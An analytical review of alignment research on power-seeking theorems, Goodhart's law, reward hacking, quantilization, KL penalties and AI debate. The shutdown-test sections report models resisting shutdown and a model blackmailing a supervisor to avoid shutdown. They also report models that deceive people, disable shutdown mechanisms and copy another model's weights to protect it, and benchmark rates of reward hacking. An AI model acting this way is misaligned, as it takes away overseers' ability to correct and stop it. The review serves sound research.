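Trained systems are rarely optimal, and Turner came to doubt that reward maximization describes them correctly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has *n* distinct rearrangements that lead to the larger one, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger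 set as favour the smaller one.

The robot that picks the best of its four states satisfies this condition with *n* = 3. So does a robot that always picks the worst state, since being off has the lowest reward in only a quarter of the orderings. A robot that shuts down regardless of its settings does not satisfy it.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrated the idea with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. An early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of reward could send it elsewhere. Now suppose an algorithm can explore further, and the first room contains a key and a later room contains a sword. The player stays if the key is worth more and leaves if the sword is, so swapping the two rewards changes its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better training methods are generally more retargetable,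 because people want methods they can direct at many tasks. On this view, today's weaker systems are safe because they can't carry out the plans needed to seek power, and more capable ones will tend to seek it.

That still leaves open which settings training will produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, represented the goal an agent learns during training as a reward function. The goal must make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, but it need not be the goal the designers intended. In the game CoinRun, for instance, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far end could learn to reach either the coin or the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

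Krakovna and Kramar then placed the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or continue. None of the states it can reach appeared in training, so the training data do not limit the rewards it assigns to them. Swapping those rewards between states therefore gives another goal that fits the data equally well. If the agent is patient enough and can reach *n* states it can revisit indefinitely, shutdown is optimal for at most one in every *n* + 1 goals that fit the data. With three such states, the limit is again a quarter.

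Their shutdown state is even less attractive than the one in the office example, because the agent collects its reward only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay from the next step onward is worth ten times its reward, so shutdown is optimal only if its reward is more than ten times that state's reward.

To turn this count into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the data. They wanted later work to examine or relax simplifying assumptions such as this one and the complete break between training and the new situation.

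### What randomly chosen desires favour

Gallow instead tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a random number to every complete way the world could be. He sets aside two doubts he considers fair, that an intelligent machine might have no desires at all and that training it for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task than anything else. He then asks what follows if Sia does have desires and they are random.

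If Sia faces a single choice between any two options, including survival and shutdown, she is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow's result differs from the Pac-Man result because the two models describe shutdown differently. The Pac-Man model treats everything after death as one state. In Gallow's model, Sia may care about what happens after she is gone, so shutdown covers as wide a range of possible outcomes as survival.

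Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom predicted. She tends to choose options that give her more choices later, though he argues that this differs from seeking survival, resources or power in any ordinary sense. And when she has more than two options, she tends to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain outcome, while two others each have 100 equally likely outcomes. The good and bad outcomes of each uncertain option mostly cancel, so its expected value is close to average, while the certain outcome may be very good or very bad. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, she picks the certain option about 48 percent of the time and each of the others about 26 percent.

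Gallow concludes that these biases lend at best weak support to the prediction that superintelligence will end in catastrophe by default. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards preserving desires. They argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin questions the thesis at an earlier step, arguing in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the main philosophical accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal do not support a dangerous form of convergence.

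### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' result addresses the wrong stage of the argument. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent that is already pursuing a catastrophic goal, but not why the agent would have tried to disempower people in the first place. An agent could avoid shutdown to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

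Turner and colleagues might reply that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and that people could use those resources to close its options off. But an agent that wants options won't necessarily want to take over. Thorstad notes Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. The agent also may not value options enough to cause a catastrophe.

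The objection is weaker against the case for corrigibility. Designers have reason to worry about any agent that resists correction, whether or not it wants to rule the world, because they may discover only later that its goals are wrong.

### How many states is shutdown?

The counting argument also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. The only activity there is harmless and internal, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

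Suppose the office robot has its three parking places and a Dreamland of nine states, all twelve with different rewards. The highest reward is in Dreamland under three quarters of the orderings, so the robot now "tends" to retire, even though the only change is in how being off is described.

Thorstad offers defenders two replies. The first is to accept that agents would tend to enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless. The second is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are all much the same and value them equally. He finds the second reply more plausible, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states as if each were equally likely to be the agent's favourite. A defender could add that most goals concern the outside world and so distinguish between parking places more than between dreams. This may well be true, but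 it is an assumption about the content of the agent's goals, and the theorem was supposed to hold without one.

Turner and Tadepalli's own game contains a similar case. Suppose the player dies unless it presses "down", one of five actions. If rearranging the agent's settings changes which action it favours, four fifths of the arrangements favour another action, and the player dies. If rearranging them changes which final outcome it favours, most arrangements favour survival, and the player presses "down". Turner and Tadepalli consider the ability to redirect an agent among outcomes more useful and more worrying. But one can't predict what an agent will do by counting arrangements without knowing what its settings control.

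### What rearranged rewards reveal about a real agent

An agent maximizes its own reward function, not the rearrangements of it, so counting rearrangements can predict its behaviour only if it could easily have had one of the others. Thorstad doubts that it usually could. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers describes someone who enjoys robbery and hates helping, but it does not follow that Thorstad came close to being that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options multiplies the rearrangements that favour crime but hardly changes the chance that he will commit a crime.

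Krakovna and Kramar use their equal-probability assumption to try to connect the count to a real agent, and Thorstad challenges that assumption in his paper on the shutdown problem. Suppose an agent comes across its first albino snake, which is unattended, and can walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. If training doesn't constrain what the agent does in unfamiliar states, a goal that favours theft is as likely as its counterpart that favours walking away. But a language model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, because it has learned about theft and snakes in general.

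The CoinRun agent's behavior partly supports Thorstad. The agent pursued the wrong goal in a new situation, as Krakovna and Kramar feared, but the goal wasn't arbitrary. It had learned to run to the place where the coin had always been during training. Estimating how often trained agents avoid shutdown therefore requires evidence about how training generalizes, and the number of compatible reward functions is a poor substitute. Thorstad agrees that training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more would make systems safer.

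Thorstad's own evidence that systems learn good values is also limited. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands the moral problem, but the dispute over value learning was about whether such a system would act on that understanding. Thorstad has shown that the theorems don't establish catastrophic pursuit, but not that it is unlikely.

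### A more general version

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts much of this criticism but thinks the thesis contains an important truth. He models an agent moving through a finite decision tree, without the reward functions and repeated states of reinforcement learning. Some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and the agent maximizes the expected utility of the final outcome. He assumes only that its utility function is random in a broad sense: no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

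In this setting, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves results for several versions of "wider":

- If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If it extends the other position's range in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.
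- If it extends the range in every direction only after someone relabels the outcomes, the agent is still more likely than not to choose it.

Survival usually meets the first condition. A dead agent cannot act, so it has only one lottery available, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by choosing to do nothing. This argument does not depend on the number of states, so dividing the shutdown state into many dreams would not reverse it, as long as a running agent could have the same dreams. Free information meets a weaker form of the first condition, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may come close to meeting the second condition if they help with almost any goal.

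Real choices seldom fit these conditions neatly, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. The office robot's four final states illustrate the proof. In one position, the robot can rule out any one state, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. In a second position, it can raise the chance of any one state to one half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the others.

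| Robot | Rule out one state | Favour one state |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three states worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one state worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A robot satisfied with every state but one would choose the position most likely to avoid that state, while a robot satisfied with only one state would choose the position most likely to reach it. We can't predict which position a random robot would choose without knowing which kind is more common.

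The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an expected utility maximizer wants, it can't do better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as good. An agent may still decline to gamble for it. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, a 70 percent chance of absolute power is worth 0.7, so an agent would take the gamble if its alternative were worth 0.5 but not if it were worth 0.9. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and relatively little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals and pursuing power is risky.

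One agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and will not defer, power is at least partly competitive, a case Tarsney leaves for later work. He also does not argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, but he points out that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

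### Shutdown tests on language models

Language models let researchers test for shutdown resistance directly. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. According to Thorstad, each model worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, it received a message warning that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

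With no instruction about how to respond to shutdown, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted it in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the message made clear that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2 percent with the strongest version, that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction" (quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*).

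Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, than when it was in the user's message. CleanTechnica's *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior* (2025) quotes an earlier abstract of the study, which reported sabotage in up to 97 percent of trials.

Critics blamed ambiguous instructions for the models' resistance to shutdown, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, and a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team supports them. Thorstad reports that Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda gave three leading models the strengthened instructions and explained that they could comply by continuing to request the next task. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when the researchers told the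 models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped out.

A model with a drive to survive should have resisted more after hearing that reason, so the follow-up is good evidence against the most dramatic reading of the experiments. But instrumental convergence predicts that even an agent without a survival drive will avoid shutdown, because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. The original results fit that prediction reasonably well. The clearer instructions seem to have worked by making compliance part of the task.

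Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that this is much evidence about catastrophes, because the maths task involved no serious harm and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models. He also describes an experiment with a more harmful result. Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

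A later result fits the thesis less well. Fortune (2026) reported in April that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz had given seven models a task that would shut down another AI model. All seven acted to protect the other model. The researchers described models deceiving people, disabling the shutdown mechanism, pretending to be aligned and copying the other model's weights to another location. Protecting the other model conflicted with the assigned task, so it was not a means of completing that task. A more natural explanation is that the models picked up a protective tendency in training, which a theorem about randomly chosen goals could not have predicted.

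## Proxy objectives and limits on optimization

The power-seeking theorems concern agents with randomly chosen goals. Designers choose goals deliberately, but they seldom have a formula for what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for the real one. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", meaning once somebody uses it to steer behaviour. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) quotes this beside Marilyn Strathern's more familiar version from 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Its example is colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

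The usual informal remedy is to avoid optimizing the proxy too hard. This doesn't specify how hard is too hard, or what it would mean for a machine to optimize less.

### Four mechanisms

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. Imagine a coach who picks basketball players by height:

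- **Regressional:** height and skill are imperfectly correlated, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
- **Extremal:** the relationship changes at the extremes. Exceptionally tall people may have health problems that make them worse players.
- **Causal:** raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Thick-soled shoes make the team taller but no better.
- **Adversarial:** other people exploit the proxy, as the rat catchers did.

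The regressional kind is the mildest. Suppose a candidate's score is their true skill plus an independent error, and skill and error follow bell curves with the same spread. A candidate who scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average. The coach will be disappointed, but the highest scorer is still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayes' rule can correct for this. It treats the extremal kind as more worrying, because a system's behaviour can change sharply and with little warning as the system becomes more powerful. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* argues that even weak optimization makes people more likely to miss their target. In this example, however, optimization leads the coach to overestimate a choice that is still an improvement.

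### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit something people value. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point a robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot maximizes a proxy that counts only some of the attributes.

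One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2 each, the other two start at 6 each, and none can fall below 0.

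| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 each | 6 each | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 each | 6 each | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, then does more harm than good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimization converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Their main theorem is that optimization eventually pushes utility down to or below any given level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires compactness, which roughly means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

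In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because the harm also depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. If the recommender had started with a true utility of 12, optimizing the proxy would have raised it to 14.1, because diversity and well-being cannot go below 0. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though a proxy can do harm under those functions too. Neth instead assumes that the best achievable states don't leave every omitted feature at its minimum. A robot that minimizes all of these features must then miss the best states, but whether it leaves people worse off than before still depends on where they started.

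Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, which is what designers of impact penalties hope for. The second is for people to keep replacing the proxy so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. This remedy also needs a corrigible robot, because people must be able to replace the proxy whenever they want.

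### Hackable proxies

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high proxy reward in a way its designers did not want. In a well-known case from 2016, a boat in a racing game circled endlessly to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

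Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply cleans some set of rooms. It gives some outcomes of different value the same score, but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. Rounding the values can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting each as 1 causes no reversal. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen.

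The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both the two-room proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first robot scores higher on the proxy despite earning less true reward, so the proxy is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Their abstract mentions only the first possibility. The second includes proxies such as the true reward multiplied by two, which is no simpler than the true reward.

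The proof is easiest for an agent that can pick a policy at random once and then stick to it. Suppose one policy is best on both the true reward and the proxy, and another is worst on both. On each measure, any other policy scores the same as some random mixture of these two. Suppose a policy's true reward equals that of a mixture with a 70 percent chance of the best policy, while its proxy reward equals that of a 50 percent mixture. A 60 percent mixture then scores higher than that policy on the proxy and lower on the true reward. To rule out such reversals, the two percentages must match for every policy, which makes the rankings identical.

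Considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or that are nearly deterministic, doesn't make a useful unhackable proxy possible. Skalse and colleagues found that such proxies do exist when an agent has a finite list of policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the theorem. The original fails, for example, when there are only two policies, because a proxy can only agree with the true ranking, reverse it or rank the two equally, and none of these is a useful simplification. The corrected version requires that the policies not all lie on one line when described by how often they take each action in each state.

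The definition is very strict, since one reversed pair is enough, however unlikely the agent is to encounter it. Skalse and colleagues observe that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a policy that neglects the dishes and solves climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and argues that a better one would specify what counts as a reasonable proxy and how low the true reward must fall. The theorem shows that hacking is nearly always possible, but how often it happens has to be measured in experiments. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues cite, optimizing hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

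### Choosing from the top one percent

Since nearly every proxy is hackable, designers have to limit either the policies an agent can adopt or how hard it optimizes. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer formalizes the second approach. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximizer if that counts as good enough. A quantilizer is less likely to build one if people rarely would.

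A quantilizer starts from a base distribution *D*, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by their proxy score, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction *q* of the probability, and draws one at random in proportion to its probability under *D*. With this *D*, the quantilizer imitates a person when *q* is 1, and as *q* approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

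The kept actions have a total probability of *q* under *D*, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. Let *c*(*a*) be a cost of action *a* that the proxy overlooks, and assume it is never negative. If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes *a*, then

expected cost = sum of *Q*(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ sum of (*D*(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × expected cost under *D*

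Suppose an agent has to make money on the stock market, and one in a million human trading plans would cause a crash that costs $1 billion. Drawing a plan at random from the human distribution has an expected cost of $1,000. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is at most 100 times as likely to cause a crash, which is a chance of at most one in 10,000, so its expected cost is at most $100,000. If the most profitable plan causes a crash, a maximizer always chooses it.

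Taylor also proved that if designers know only the expected cost of the base distribution, no strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher proxy score than a quantilizer. *Another view of quantilizers* reaches the same design from Goodhart's law. If a proxy is accurate on average over the base distribution but could otherwise be wrong in the worst possible way, the cautious way to optimize it is to quantilize.

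The bound limits harm only if harmful plans are rare enough in the base distribution. If one human plan in 100 would crash the market, a factor of 100 allows the quantilizer to crash it with certainty. Repeated decisions can weaken the bound further. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps on three separate days, and a person takes each step 1 percent of the time, independently. The chance that a person takes all three is one in a million. If each step makes up the top 1 percent of that day's options, a quantilizer that decides day by day takes all three for certain, so the factor of 100 has become a factor of one million. The agent could instead quantilize over complete three-day plans, which restores the original bound. But a long plan in the top 1 percent may be only slightly better per day than an average one.

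Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also needs a limit on how far the proxy can undervalue an action. Without limits on the proxy's errors, only pure imitation has a guarantee. He then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In one, the designer wanted a hopping robot to move forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and a conventional learner leaned until it fell over.

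Quantilizers beat the conventional learner on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines is more favourable than these results.

A simple approximation of a quantilizer works for language models. If a program samples 100 answers and returns the one with the highest score, no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so the same bound applies. According to a comment in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

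### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually limit optimization in a different way. They maximize

average score − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. A quantilizer limits this ratio for every answer, while the penalty limits only the average of its logarithm. A model under the penalty can therefore make a very rare answer many times more likely, as long as that answer stays rare.

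Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this matters when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the starting model's chance of giving an answer that is overrated by at least *t* is 1/*t*². A new model can exploit these answers at almost no penalty:

| Overrating of the exploited answers | Old chance | New chance | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
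|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | about 10 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 0.00015 |

In the second row, 99.999 percent of the answers come from the old distribution, so true quality has hardly changed, yet the score has risen by 10. If the errors had a light tail, with the chance of an error halving for each additional point of size, the same rise would need a KL divergence of about 6.9, no matter how large the exploited errors were.

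Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty enough makes true quality arbitrarily high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the outcome depends on how heavy-tailed the errors are. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

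The negative theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues thought ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, possibly with real gains in quality. They expected some common variants to fail, such as adjusting β to hold the divergence near a target.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. They also searched for strings of text that Starling would overrate. Using the best string they found 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They could not rule out worse cases, because there were more than 10<sup>2000</sup> possible strings.

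Light tails did not rule out harm from over-optimization, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that optimizing small reward models too far lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspected that errors depend on quality, which would violate the assumption of independence. In their example, quality follows a bell curve, and the score has errors only when quality is between −1 and 1. The errors average to zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for high enough scores mostly picks answers from this range. Kwa and colleagues state that quality approaches 0 as the score rises. It actually approaches 1, because answers at the top of the range need the smallest errors to reach a given score, but their point stands because quality still stops improving. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalization that does not assume independence.

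### Reward hacking in language models

Reward models are still easy to fool in particular ways. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the reward model. On average, the models preferred the good answer 67.5 to 84.1 percent of the time. On an attack called hedge stripping, one model preferred the good answer in only 21 percent of pairs. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most attacks.

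*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language models with access to tools took illegitimate shortcuts. Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models, including R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1, tried to change the constraints of a task to succeed. Opus 4.5 avoided these shortcuts and still completed 88.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4o, which had an exploit rate of 0.9 percent.

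*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, highlights a comparison between two related models on this benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, had the 13.9 percent rate. Goodhart's law would predict this difference if reinforcement learning applies more optimization pressure, but the comparison covers only one pair of models. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling rates from different tests and recommends that each report state whether the model could see the tests or the scoring code, how the researchers decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

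*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in 21 text games to make hacking easier to identify. Each model plays five runs of three games in every environment, and the researchers record how many runs contain a hack and how many games the model wins without hacking. Of the models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined little hacking with many honest wins. But a model's hacking rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another, even when the loopholes were of the same type, so a single overall rate would mean little.

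### Why the slogan has lasted

Goodhart's law has held up better than most informal claims in alignment, partly because it can be read as a very weak claim. If it means only that optimizing a proxy *can* make things worse, it is nearly true by definition. Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that if a proxy ranks policies differently from the true goal, then unless the proxy is useless, it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order. The law is also hard to refute. Because it covers four mechanisms, almost any disappointing result can count as an example, and people can explain a success by supposing that nobody optimized hard enough.

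The claim that optimizing a proxy always makes things worse is false. The coach still gets a better-than-average player, the recommender that starts at 12 ends above 12, and improvement can continue without limit when errors are independent and light-tailed.

But the slogan has also held up in experiments. A test needs only a proxy, something that optimizes it, and a better measure of the goal that is hidden from the optimizer. Researchers could run such tests with racing games and small reward models, whereas the shutdown problem concerned agents that did not yet exist. The formal work then showed that the outcome depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall, how heavy the tails are, and how safe the base distribution is.

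The evidence is weakest for the claim that alarmed early alignment researchers, that a slightly wrong goal in a very powerful agent would be catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that the main papers on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, do not address which models could be informative about extinction. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, utility can fall without limit only if some attribute omitted from the proxy can. Whether the real world meets that condition is an empirical question that their theorem does not answer.

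## Debate: a proposal that arrived with a mathematical analogy

A person's verdict on an answer is also a proxy, and it becomes less reliable as questions get harder. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other so that a weaker judge can tell which one is right. Most of the proposals discussed so far were described informally before anyone formalized them, but the first paper on debate included a theorem.

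Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information. If the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might say Alaska and Bob might say Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought about passports, but each debater has a reason to raise whatever the other left out. After training, the system can answer without a debate, whereas Overman and Bayati's calibrated overseers check an agent's actions while it works.

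The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

### What a fast judge can learn from a debate

The theorem comes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, *n*. For a question 100 symbols long, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps takes 10,000, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps takes about 10<sup>30</sup>. A polynomial-time judge is fast and never makes a mistake, but it cannot carry out an enormous search.

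Working alone, this judge can solve only problems that have a fast solution. If somebody supplies an answer, the judge can also handle problems whose answers are quick to check, such as a very large sudoku. A debate adds objections to the answer, replies to the objections and so on.

Suppose an American traveller hates the cold and has no passport, but can get one in time. Alice proposes a destination, Bob raises one objection, and the judge decides.

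| Alice proposes | Bob objects that the traveller has no passport | Bob objects that it is cold |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Bali | Alice wins | Alice wins |

This game tree has four possible endings. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob mentions the cold and wins. If she proposes Bali, both objections fail, so her best move is also the right answer. The judge sees only one of the four debates, but that debate is good evidence about the whole tree, because Bob would have used a better objection if he had one. With two choices at each of 100 turns, the tree has 2<sup>100</sup> endings, but the judge still reads only 100 statements.

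PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. For example, if Alice reports the result of a trillion-step calculation, she also states what the computer's memory contained halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after 40 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

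Counting primes works the same way. There are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. In each round, she has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

| Alice's claim | Her split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
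| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge has done four additions and checked one number. Bob's task is much harder because he must know in every round which of Alice's two counts is wrong. For numbers up to 100 binary digits long, no known method could do this in a reasonable time. This difficulty doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

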